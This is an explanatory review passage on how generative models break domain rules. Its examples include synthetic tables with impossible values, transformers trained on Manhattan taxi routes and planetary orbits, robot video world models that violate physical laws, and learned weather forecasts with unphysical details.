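The allowed values of a column can then have gaps. Suppose a shop sells parcels that weigh either 1 to 3 kg or 6 to 8 kg. The rules are that the weight is at least 1 kg, at most 8 kg, and either at most 3 kg or at least 6 kg. The new layer moves an invalid weight to the nearest allowed one, so 4 kg becomes 3, 5 kg becomes 6, and 9 kg becomes 8. If the four limits were themselves columns in the table, the layer would first have to make sure they allowed at least one weight. It would do this by deriving two more rules: the overall minimum cannot exceed the overall maximum, and at least one of the two ranges must not be empty.

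Stoian and Giunchiglia tested the same five generators on five datasets with 12 to 18 rules each. In 13 of the 25 combinations of generator and dataset, more than half the rows were invalid, and on a dataset of house sales, all five generators had a violation rate of 100%. With the older layer, which could enforce only the linear rules, the rate was still above 50% in five combinations. The new layer reduced it to zero in all of them.

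The new layer also raised F1 in 19 of the 20 combinations that involved classification, whereas discarding the invalid rows lowered it in 17. The largest gain, for GOGGLE on the cervical cancer data, was from 0.039 to 0.253, which is still low. The new layer had a higher F1 than the older one in 13 of the 20.

### Impossible codes in cancer records

Most of these datasets are small, and the generators in both studies date from 2022 or earlier. In *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets*, Escudié, Barnes and colleagues (2026) tested seven generators, including two diffusion models and a language model, on one million cases from Germany's cancer registries. They tuned every generator except the language model, GReaT, which needed so much computation that they trained it on only 10,000 cases and generated only 10,000 with it.

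Each record contains a full diagnosis code and, in a separate column, a shorter code for the disease group. The full code must begin with the short one, so C61.9 can go only with C61, the code for prostate cancer. The 556 full codes and 108 short ones can form 60,048 pairs, of which 556 are valid. Another rule restricts each of 15 groups of genital tumours to one sex.

| Generator | Distinct invalid pairs of codes | Rows with an invalid pair (%) | Rows with a tumour impossible for the sex (%) |
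|---|---|---|---|
| GReaT (10,000 rows) | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PrivSyn | 761 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| TabDDPM | 4,889 | 1.07 | 0.02 |
| TVAE | 2,559 | 21.13 | 0.19 |
| TableDiffusion | 598 | 24.93 | 0.02 |
| CTGAN | 39,379 | 46.41 | 0.57 |
| PGM | 27,953 | 93.48 | 7.97 |

All six generators that ran at full scale produced invalid pairs. TableDiffusion produced the fewest distinct ones, 598, and CTGAN produced the most, 39,379, which is about two thirds of all the invalid pairs that exist. GReaT produced none, but it generated only 10,000 rows, so this is weaker evidence than a full-scale run would give. Still, a generator with TabDDPM's error rate would have produced about 107 invalid rows in a sample of that size, so GReaT probably learned the rule better than most. It also reproduced fewer of the real combinations of values than most of the other generators.

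Generators can rank in opposite orders depending on whether we count distinct invalid pairs or the rows that contain them. TableDiffusion has the fewest distinct invalid pairs of the six, but they affect a quarter of its rows, so each pair appears about 417 times on average. TabDDPM has 4,889 distinct invalid pairs, which appear about twice each. TableDiffusion may have fewer distinct pairs partly because it generated only about 70% of the categories in the real data, leaving fewer codes to combine incorrectly, while TabDDPM generated nearly all of them.

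The share of wrong rows is the better guide to how much of a table to distrust. The number of distinct pairs is more relevant to someone correcting the mistakes by hand, but it can match the real table's even when most rows are wrong. In the Adult census dataset, each of 16 diplomas corresponds to exactly one number of years in school. *Synthesis Without Training* (2026) reports that the generator TabTreeFormer produced exactly 16 distinct pairs of diploma and years, as in the real table, but 61.1% of its rows had the wrong number of years for the diploma. TabDiff, a diffusion model, produced 30 distinct pairs, but only 0.19% of its rows were wrong.

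PGM's output is the clearest example of a table that matches the statistics but is full of impossible rows. The average error in its single-column frequencies was 0.0000 to four decimal places. It also scored better than TableDiffusion and CTGAN on Escudié and colleagues' main measure, the average error over pairs of columns. Yet 93% of its rows contained contradictory codes, and in about one row in twelve the patient had a tumour of an organ that the recorded sex does not have. Averaging over every pair of columns can hide even an error this large in a single pair.

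### Letting language models find the rules

A constraint layer needs someone to write the rules. Zhao and colleagues used language-model agents to do this for seven public tables. An agent receives a description of the table, a summary of each column and 100 sample rows, and proposes rules that a program can run. The program checks each rule against the whole training table and keeps it if it holds for at least 99.5% of the rows to which it applies. If a rule fails, the agent receives up to 20 rows that broke it and can revise the rule up to three times. On a table of news articles, this feedback raised the average number of surviving rules from 19 to 46.

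Zhao and colleagues tested the rules on real rows that the agent had not seen and on a copy of each row with one value changed to break a known rule. For logical dependencies, the rules that GPT-5.6 Luna found with checking and revision correctly classified 98.7% of these rows as valid or invalid, compared with 72.1% for rules from a single prompt without checking. For equations, rules from a single prompt were already 97.5% accurate.

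The researchers then applied the discovered rules to tables from four ordinary generators. Where the agents had found equations, between 98% and 100% of the generated rows broke at least one. Equations are a strict test for decimals, since a subtotal that is off by a penny can count as a violation. But the numbers also followed the equations only loosely, and even the best two generators had an average $R^2$ of just 0.45. TabDDPM broke the fewest logical dependencies, but its rows were, on average, the furthest from the region that the inequalities allow.

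A separate program repairs the rows, fixing categories first, then equations, then inequalities. To fix order 2 in the table above, it could change the subtotal to £15, the price to £4 or the quantity to 2.4. It picks one column to change for the whole table, preferring the one whose values would then look most like the real ones. For order 3, it would look for the smallest total change, taking into account how much each column normally varies. If the two date columns varied equally, both dates would become 6 May.

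The order matters because rules share columns. If the program fixed the inequalities first, recalculating a subtotal could push it over a limit it had just met. When Zhao and colleagues reversed these two steps on a table of basketball statistics, 24 of 36 repaired tables still broke some inequalities. With the steps in the intended order, none did. Across all seven datasets, the repaired tables broke none of the rules the program could enforce, though they may still have broken rules the agents never found.

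### When repairs distort the data

After its repair, order 3 would arrive on the day it was placed, which is possible. But if 10% of the generated orders had arrived before they were placed, the repair would give all of those orders a delivery time of exactly zero. No ordinary shop's records have a spike like that, so the table would be implausible even though the repair had removed the impossible rows.

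The same kind of pile-up can improve a synthetic table, but only if real rows also gather near the boundary. For the rule about the edges of steel defects, the constraint layer raised the average share of generated rows in the narrow band along the boundary from 17% to 64%, close to the real table's 68%.

Zhao and colleagues' repairs made some synthetic tables more useful for training predictors and others less useful. In the basketball data, the repair made one column's values agree with all the others, but a predictor trained on CTGAN's repaired table did worse on real players than one trained on the unrepaired table, with $R^2$ falling from 0.71 to 0.61. A check of single columns would have missed this damage, because the individual columns had become slightly more similar to the real ones. For a table of a steel company's electricity use, the average $R^2$ across four generators rose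 from 0.49 to 0.98. Most of that gain came from one generator whose unrepaired table had produced a predictor worse than always guessing the average, but the other three improved as well.

### When a rule is only a coincidence

A combination missing from a table may just be rare, as with the South Korean travel records, and an agent can mistake its absence for a rule. If the combination occurs in one real case in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 rows has a 37% chance of not containing it. When the sample lacks it, checking the rule against that same sample can't reveal the mistake. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their check establishes "empirical consistency, not semantic correctness".

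Language models have an advantage over programs that see only numbers, because they can tell from the names of two columns that delivery comes after ordering. No sample of valid rows contains that information. But people who know what the columns mean also write doubtful rules. Stoian and Giunchiglia wrote rules for the house sales by hand and kept those that every real row satisfied. One requires a house in either of two ZIP codes near Seattle to cost more than $400,000, though a cheaper sale there would be unusual, not impossible. Escudié and colleagues treated a patient's age as a violation if it lay outside the range observed for that type of tumour, which could also rule out patients who are merely rare. They are more careful about sex, and point out that men with breast cancer could be missing from a dataset and still be valid, unlike women with prostate cancer.

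Real rows that break a rule don't prove it wrong either. *TabSCM* (2026) checked whether the houses in a Californian dataset were inside California, and 2.24% of the real ones failed. The map of the state's border came from a different source, so it probably didn't quite match the dataset's locations near the edge. Zhao and colleagues deleted 787 real credit records that listed fewer accounts in total than accounts of one type. Those records were almost certainly wrong, since a total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

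Their benchmark for logical dependencies, a survey of 11,000 people about social anxiety, has the opposite problem. Two annotators approved 13 rules for it, including one that people with very high anxiety are between 20 and 49 years old. All 651 such people in the survey fit the rule. But even a random sample of that size could plausibly include no one outside the age range if up to about 0.5% of very anxious people were older or younger. A program that enforced this rule would change the age of a very anxious 55-year-old to under 50. The finished table would have a violation rate of zero, but anyone who used it to plan treatment would find no very anxious people over 49.

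## Does accurate prediction show that a model has learned the rules?

If a generator had fully learned the rules of its domain, nobody would need to repair the rows it produces. Researchers have tested whether almost always predicting correctly shows that a model has learned the rules, and whether producing something impossible shows that it hasn't. They used taxi rides and planetary orbits, where they know the rules exactly. They look for a world model, which here means a learned representation of how a domain is laid out and how it changes.

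### Taxi rides through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on driving directions for Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and the move to make at each intersection, such as "north" or "southwest". A move is legal if a street leaves the current intersection in that direction. The models never received the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

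One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with distances altered to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks. All three did very well at ordinary prediction. Their most probable next move was legal more than 99% of the time, and the first model found the true shortest route between 97% of new pairs of intersections.

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect 4 to explain why accurate prediction doesn't show that a model has learned the rules. Two players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions. It can make an illegal move only after a column fills up.

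They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, every continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. They sampled 30 continuations of the first route and checked whether the model also gave each move in them a probability above 1% after the second route. The random-walk model passed in half of the cases and the shortest-route model in a tenth. When the test covered only the next move, the random-walk model passed every time.

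To see what kind of city the routes implied, the researchers asked each model for routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. A program then traced the routes on a map that had all the real intersections but, at first, no streets. For each move, it did the following:

1. If the new map already had a street leaving the intersection in that direction, the program followed it.
2. If not, but the real Manhattan had one, the program added that street.
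3. If Manhattan had no such street either, the program invented one. It could lead to any intersection within a set distance, and the program chose the one that let it follow the most later moves.

The program also limited the number of streets at each intersection and left out routes it could not fit. This procedure favours the model by using real streets wherever possible. Even so, the random-walk model's map was a tangle in which some streets labelled northwest headed east and others could exist only as flyovers.

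About 20% of this model's routes were invalid. To test whether occasional errors could explain the tangled map, Vafa and colleagues took valid routes and changed the label of one move in 20% of them. The map rebuilt from those routes looked much more like Manhattan than the model's map did. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real street map.

The researchers tested the models on detours by replacing some of their moves with other legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. When they replaced 10% of moves at random, the shortest-route model completed only 8% of its rides, while the random-walk model still completed all of its rides. But when they replaced 75% of moves with the legal move to which the model gave the lowest probability, the random-walk model completed only 51%.

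### Inside the taxi model

A tangled map can result if the model learned the wrong streets, or if it learned the right ones but failed to track the taxi's position. Changing the label of one move doesn't imitate the second problem well. It usually requires only one false street, since the rest of the route still fits the real map. When a model has the taxi's position wrong, its later moves may fit a different part of the city, and the program may have to add several false streets to accommodate them.

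In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the random-walk model's internal state to find out which had happened. At each layer, this state is a list of 1,600 numbers. They averaged the list over many visits to the same intersection to get a characteristic pattern for each one. On new rides, these patterns identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

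Vafa and colleagues had already trained a probe, a simple program that reads information from a network's internal state, and it identified the current intersection 99% of the time. That result alone does not show that the network had learned the street map. Information can be present in a network without affecting its output, and a network could encode the current intersection without encoding which streets connect it to others.

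Beckmann and colleagues therefore edited the model's internal state. They placed the taxi one move from its destination, subtracted the pattern for its real intersection, and added the pattern for another intersection that was also one move away but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the model's next move was correct from the new intersection. The model never made that move without the edit, and made it 8% of the time when the edit used the patterns of random intersections. Across the city, the edit worked in more than half of the scenes for 94% of the intersections they could test.

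For the streets, they inserted an intersection's pattern, gave the model a legal move, and checked which other intersection's pattern grew the most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. They also trained probes to use the model's internal state during ordinary rides to predict where each legal move would lead. These were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of the probes' training, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers. The resulting map is imperfect but much closer to Manhattan's than the tangled one was.

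A separate signal in the network represents the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but only 23% of the longest rides in that test reached the destination, down from 94%. This suggests that making legal moves and reaching the destination rely on different parts of the network.

### How a model with a good map makes illegal moves

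Beckmann and colleagues found that 244 dimensions contain 90% of the variation among the 4,516 patterns the network uses to represent intersections. That many patterns cannot all be at right angles in 244 dimensions, and the resulting overlap is called superposition. The average angle between a pattern and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, so a strong signal for one intersection also partly activates others. This is harmless while the correct signal is clearly the strongest. If that signal weakens, noise can make another intersection's signal stronger, and the model may then choose a move that is legal only at that other intersection.

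Many such mix-ups are harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns. The model also uses its recent positions to recover its correct location, often before it makes an illegal move.

These errors were more likely on the rides used to rebuild the map, because their starts and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The model reached the destination on 81% of these rides and made an illegal move on 8.5%. This suggests that more than half of the 20% that counted as invalid contained no illegal moves but failed to arrive. In the harshest detour test, the model made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides.

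On long rides, 57% of the illegal moves came after at least 60 moves, with at least 20 still to go. Such situations made up only 5.4% of the test and 0.1% of the training data, and the position signal was much weaker in these situations. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the noise around the signal just before an illegal move, the probability of illegal moves fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

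Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move raised the share of long rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. The model could therefore use its map better than it normally did. But more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so a weak position signal may not be the whole explanation.

The reanalysis does not rescue the other two models. The table combines results from both papers.

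| Training routes | Legal next moves | Rides completed with 10% random detours | Intersections decoded reliably | Street probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | over 99% | 8% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest routes with altered distances | over 99% | 3% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | over 99% | 100% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The models score about the same in the first column but differ enormously in the others. The model that found the shortest route 97% of the time had a poor map, while the one trained on random walks had a good one. Random walks visit streets that efficient routes avoid, but there were also far more of them (91 million, compared with 2.9 million shortest routes), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wandering.

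The training task also matters. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) added a training task in which the network predicts its own next internal state, which encourages it to summarise the past in a form it can update. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller random-walk models of the same size, this task raised the accuracy of the street probe from 81.9% to 94.8%, but the share of long rides without an illegal move rose only from 96.7% to 97.3%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better continuation scores when a model learns to predict several moves ahead, and better handling of detours when it also has a training task based on its internal states.

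The two taxi papers disagree partly about definitions. For Vafa and colleagues, a model has recovered the world only if it can produce every legal sequence and no illegal ones. The random-walk model fails that test regardless of its internal structure. Beckmann and colleagues ask whether the network contains a map and uses it, and it does.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$,

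$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. Newton's law can also answer questions that have nothing to do with the shape of an orbit. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits had learned anything like it.

They trained the model on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of positions. Its predictions for new systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Planets move so little between observations that always repeating the last position would score about 0.998, judging by the errors the paper reports. But even 100 steps ahead, the model's average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last position.

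The researchers developed the inductive bias probe to find out what the model had learned. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others when the examples allow several. The probe tests how a trained model fills in the missing answers in many small new tasks. Unlike the probes in the taxi experiment, this one doesn't read the model's internal state.

In a simpler case from the same paper, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and moves left, moves right or stays put at each step. The walks "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, briefly train the model on 100 labelled walks, and ask it to label others. They do this 100 times, each time with new random labels and the original model. A model that generalises by position should give those two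 walks matching labels every time.

Let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the label the model gives to walk $x$ after training on the small dataset $D$, and let $\phi(x)$ be the walk's true final position. The probe measures

$$\text{R-IB}=\Pr\bigl[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\bigr],$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-\Pr\bigl[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\bigr].$$

R-IB is high if walks to the same place get the same label, and D-IB is high if walks to different places often get different labels. Both are needed because a model that gave every walk the same label would have a perfect R-IB. The researchers rescale both scores so that 0 means no useful information and 1 is perfect. A transformer whose top predictions were always legal moves scored only 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB.

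A model with a low score can still have learned something useful. A transformer trained to predict moves in the board game Othello had about the same R-IB as an untrained one (0.70 and 0.71) and a lower D-IB. Yet after both were trained to identify which colour had more pieces on the board, the one that had first trained on moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the other.

Vafa and colleagues also found that models tend to treat different positions alike if the same moves are legal in both. When they trained a model to draw the Othello board, it often drew a wrong board that had exactly the right legal moves. They saw this as a sign that models learn just enough to predict the next move. However, the random-walk taxi model groups intersections in a similar way even though it has a good map.

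For orbits, the true state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. In each small task, the model had to output a simple function of that state. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

The researchers then trained the model to predict the force on a planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which distance has no effect. A simple method that received the true state and the same training examples led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible.

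If a star is much heavier than its planet, the planet's mass has almost no effect on the orbit, so the force may be impossible to work out from the orbit alone. The researchers allowed for this by including two correct force values from every test system in the training data. A model trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses also failed to produce Newton's law.

The five formulas came from different samples of one model's predictions. If those predictions follow no simple law, a search for a formula will return whatever fits each sample best. It is therefore safer to conclude that the model's force predictions did not follow Newton's law than that the model had learned five laws of its own.

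### How training choices changed what the model learned

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so at the start of training the model represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than any other two. Even in the fully trained model, the best straight-line fit between a token's internal representation and its real location had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. Such inaccurate representations of location would make it hard for the model to calculate distances, let alone forces.

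Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates instead of tokens, but this let small errors accumulate until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to cope with slightly wrong inputs. On their simplified orbits, the new version predicted more accurately than the version with tokens.

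With 100 past positions available, the model's internal state still represented the force only roughly ($R^2$ about 0.9), although it represented the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (about 0.998). When the model could use only the last two positions, it represented the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse only roughly (about 0.9).

The reason lies in Newton's equations. If $\vec r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun, $M$ is the sun's mass and $\Delta t$ is a short time step, then

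$$\vec r_{t+1}\approx 2\vec r_t-\vec r_{t-1}-(\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\lVert \vec r_t\rVert^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse without using the law of gravity, so a model that predicts accurately from them has to calculate something equivalent to the last term. A model given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

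The equation also makes the result less surprising. The force is nearly a weighted sum of the last two positions and the next one, so a linear probe could find it in almost any accurate model whose internal state contains all three. Every orbit also had a sun of the same mass, so the model never had to learn how force depends on mass. Liu and colleagues found that the model represents the right force for a sun of one particular mass, which is less than discovering Newton's law.

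The ellipse-fitting model predicted better over long periods because it uses many positions, which makes it less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Choosing the more accurate model would therefore have meant choosing the one with the less precise force. The ellipse rule holds for a single planet orbiting a star, but it would fail if a second large planet pulled the first off course. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would handle such unfamiliar cases better.

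Adding physics to the training can also improve forecasts. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to predict a planet's next position and to report its angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. The forecasts improved even though the model did not use the reported value to make them. But the researchers warn that a model can become better at reporting a physical quantity without producing more reliable long forecasts.

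### What tests of behaviour and of internal state can establish

Tests of behaviour measure how often a model breaks a rule under particular conditions. They are the only direct evidence of how it will perform, but the results depend heavily on those conditions. The shortest-route model's performance, for example, collapsed after a few detours. A small chance of error at each move also adds up over a long ride, as it does over the many rules of a table.

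A single illegal move proves that a model doesn't always follow the rule, but it doesn't show why. Beckmann and colleagues examined 94 cases in which the random-walk model had failed the test of two routes to the same intersection. In every case, the model's internal state had the correct intersection at the end of both routes, and the error arose later, during the continuation. Passing the test can also be misleading, because two routes can lead to the same wrong continuations. Early in its training, another model scored 0.40 on this test, although fewer than 2% of its long rides stayed on real streets.

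Failures are also hard to interpret in large language models. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and the force at ten of them, then asked for the values at the other positions without saying that they were forces. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training text, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied.

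Internal analysis can distinguish between such explanations. If a probe can read a quantity from the network, the network contains that information, and if editing the information changes the output in the predicted way, the network uses it. Failing to find something is weaker evidence, because the result depends on the method. In a separate test on the shortest-route model, the averaged patterns identified the current intersection 54% of the time and a trained probe did so 92% of the time, but edits based on the probe worked less often. The test that inserts an intersection's pattern can also mislead, since its scores fell late in one model's training while the model's navigation improved.

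Researchers also have to know which states and rules to look for. Beckmann and colleagues could compare the network with a complete map of Manhattan, but nobody has a comparable list of every state and rule for photographs, or for the scenes in a video generator used as a world model. An impossible shadow could therefore mean that an image generator never learned how shadows fall, or that it learned this and failed to apply it in that picture. These two problems may need different remedies. The shortest-route taxi model probably needs different training routes, while the random-walk model made fewer illegal moves when the researchers strengthened its position signal, without any retraining.

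## Can generated scenes and structures replace a simulator?

Programmers write a simulator's rules into its code, so nobody has to search its internal state for them. A weather simulator divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of fluid motion to calculate how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture change in each cell over a short time step. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the day of the forecast. A learned generator receives a similar starting point, or the first frame of a video, and produces something like what followed similar starting points in its training data. Those data may be recordings, simulator output or a mixture. Many learned weather models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

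Learned generators are attractive mainly because they are fast, but they can also cover more situations than simulators. A video generator can start from a photograph of any kitchen, while someone has to model the kitchen before a robotics simulator can use it. For some things, such as how a pedestrian will react to a delivery robot, nobody has equations to put into a simulator.

### A false contact in a robot's plan

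A robot can use a video generator to choose between plans by generating a video of each one and picking a plan whose video ends with the task done. Suppose the task is to put a mug on a shelf, and one plan closes the gripper two centimetres short of the handle. In reality, the gripper would close on air, but the generated video might show the mug rising with it. The error may be visible only in the few frames where the mug starts to move, because a mug held in a gripper does travel with it. The last frame shows the mug on the shelf, so the planner counts the plan as a success.

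Comparing more plans increases the chance that a generated video will make a bad plan look successful. If each video has an independent 20% chance of showing a false contact that makes its plan seem to work, then among ten plans that would all fail in reality, the chance that at least one looks successful is 89%.

In November 2026, Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *RoboProbe*, reported how often such errors occur. They took 239 tasks from 12 public robot datasets, including pouring, pressing buttons and using tools. Five generators received the first frame of a real recording and a written instruction, and produced 761 videos in total. Two annotators independently checked each video against five laws:

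- **Contact:** an object starts to move only after the robot touches it.
- **Persistence:** objects do not duplicate, vanish or appear from nowhere.
- **Solidity:** solid things do not pass through each other.
- **Robot shape:** the robot's joints can move, but its rigid parts keep their shape.
- **Object shape:** a rigid object keeps its shape and appearance.

Before discussing their disagreements, the annotators agreed on 85.7% of videos for robot shape, the lowest rate, and 94.6% for persistence, the highest. The table shows the percentage of videos that broke each law according to the annotators' final labels.

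| Generator | Contact | Persistence | Solidity | Robot shape | Object shape | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3 Nano | 19.7 | 12.6 | 10.5 | 73.8 | 23.7 | 28.1 |
| ABot-PhysWorld | 36.9 | 13.8 | 14.6 | 75.0 | 32.8 | 34.6 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 43.2 | 15.9 | 11.4 | 91.7 | 29.4 | 38.3 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 44.8 | 30.4 | 21.6 | 55.6 | 46.7 | 39.8 |
| Wan2.2 5B | 80.5 | 56.2 | 53.1 | 82.4 | 57.6 | 66.0 |

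The top three are world models built for robots and other physical machines, and the other two are general video generators. The comparison is slightly uneven because Cosmos3 Nano attempted all 239 tasks and the others about 130 each. The last column averages the five rates, so it understates how many videos contain at least one violation. A false contact can change the outcome of a plan, while a slightly bent forearm may not. Even the best generator produced false contacts in about a fifth of its videos.

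The robot-shape column leaves out 95 videos, about one in eight, in which a new robot arm or a human hand appeared and did the task while the original robot never moved. A planner that checked only the final frame would count these videos as successes too.

### Measuring the violations

Yang and colleagues also built a program, RoboProbe, to detect violations automatically. To check the robot's shape, it picks points on a rigid part in an early frame and tracks their positions in three dimensions. For each later frame $t$, it finds the rotation $R_t$ and shift $T_t$ that best carry the original points $x_i(0)$ to their new positions $x_i(t)$. The remaining error, as a fraction of the part's length $L$, is

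$$r_i(t)=\frac{\lVert R_t\,x_i(0)+T_t-x_i(t)\rVert}{L}.$$

Apart from tracking errors, a rotation and a shift can fully account for the motion of a rigid part, so the remaining error is zero. Bending leaves an error that they can't remove. The program scores each part by the frame with the largest error, since a deformation may be brief.

The researchers compared detectors by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC that Sarkar and colleagues used, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. RoboProbe averaged 0.894 over the five laws. They also tested three vision-language models, which judged 16 evenly spaced frames from each video, and the best of these, Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 0.828.

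The difference was largest for solidity (0.894 against 0.781), where it came entirely from choosing better frames. RoboProbe reconstructs the objects in three dimensions and finds the moments when one may be passing through another, but Gemini still makes the final judgement. Gemini also contributes to the scores for contact, persistence and object shape. So for four of the five laws, the experiment compares a language model aided by geometry with one that isn't.

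RoboProbe isn't accurate enough to be a reliable safety check. It flagged between 8% and 18% of real recordings as impossible, depending on the physical law tested. It reported solidity violations in 32.3% of ABot-PhysWorld's videos, while annotators found them in only 14.6%. More than half of those warnings were therefore false. On an outside benchmark, its AUROC was 0.051 higher than Gemini's for solidity, but no more than 0.015 higher for contact and object appearance.

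Other tests convert the movements in a generated video into robot commands and run them in a simulator. The simulation would expose the plan that misses the mug, but only if someone has already modelled the scene. A mistake in the conversion can also make a good plan fail.

### Accurate forecasts with unphysical details

Weather offers a stronger case for replacing simulators, because anyone can compare a forecast with what happened. *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) compares Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, with the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), where Bonavita works. Learned models of this kind run about 10,000 times faster than the physics-based system. Pangu-Weather was about as accurate as ECMWF's standard forecast for the first three days and slightly more accurate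 from then to day ten. But it did worse than the average of ECMWF's ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions.

The details were less realistic. Pangu-Weather's grid points are about 28 km apart, but its forecasts lacked energy in features smaller than about 500 to 700 km. Air rose and sank about 40% more weakly than in a physics-based model at the same nominal resolution. Its forecast of Typhoon Doksuri more than five days ahead was also too weak. Lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and Pangu-Weather predicted 986 hPa, while ECMWF's model predicted 957 and the real typhoon reached 944.

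Training on average error encourages this smoothing. Suppose a storm will bring winds of 20 m/s to either town A or town B, with equal probability, and leave the other calm. A forecast that puts the storm in A is perfect half the time and otherwise has a squared error of 400 in each town, so its total squared error averages 400. A forecast of 10 m/s in both towns always has a total of 200, so it scores better even though it describes weather that cannot happen. Pangu-Weather was trained on absolute error, which also tends to produce smooth forecasts.

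Bonavita also checked whether the winds agreed with the pressure. Away from the equator, the push of air towards low pressure nearly balances the sideways deflection caused by the Earth's rotation. This fixes the approximate speed of large-scale winds:

$$V_g=\frac{1}{f}\,\lVert\nabla\Phi\rVert .$$

Here $\nabla\Phi$ describes how steeply a surface of equal pressure slopes, and $f$ depends on latitude. Real winds depart from this geostrophic balance, especially where air is rising and rain is forming. As Pangu-Weather's forecasts went on, these departures shrank faster than the balanced wind, so the wind and pressure became less consistent with each other.

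In *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026), Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues extended these checks to five models, using ten-day forecasts started on each day of 2020. One is HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) introduced another, NeuralGCM, a hybrid that calculates large-scale flow from equations and uses a neural network for smaller processes such as cloud formation. The other three are entirely learned.

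| Model | Drift in total water (% per day) | Finest scale kept after 12 hours (km) | Finest scale kept after 10 days (km) | Excess wind–pressure mismatch after 10 days (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | −0.10 | 112 | 112 | 0.17 |
| NeuralGCM | +0.02 | 315 | 315 | −0.50 |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.27 | 269 | 505 | 1.76 |
| GraphCast | +0.18 | 320 | 1,127 | 2.08 |
| FuXi | not measured | 334 | 3,128 | 28.79 |

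Water can enter and leave the air, so Kasteleyn and colleagues measured drift relative to ERA5. By the tenth day, GraphCast had about 1.8% more water than ERA5. The "finest scale kept" is the size below which a forecast has less than half the energy in ERA5. The mismatch is also relative to ERA5, so NeuralGCM's negative value means its winds followed the idealised balance more closely than they should. The physics-based model loses water too, so relying on equations doesn't guarantee an exact water budget.

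### Realistic energy that moves the wrong way

Newer models avoid much of the blur by generating many possible forecasts instead of one average. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these models also reproduce how the atmosphere moves energy between scales. Large-scale air flow behaves approximately like a two-dimensional fluid, in which energy passes on balance from smaller eddies to larger ones.

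Three entirely learned models (GenCast, AIFS-ENS and FourCastNet 3) had realistic amounts of energy at each scale. But small-scale energy decreased over the five-day forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, while it built up in GenCast and AIFS-ENS and stayed about the same in FourCastNet 3. The ensemble version of NeuralGCM showed the expected decrease but had too little small-scale energy overall. A single map from GenCast could therefore have a realistic mix of large and small features while the forecast moved energy incorrectly. The evidence is limited because the researchers used one starting date and inferred the movement of energy from changes at each scale.

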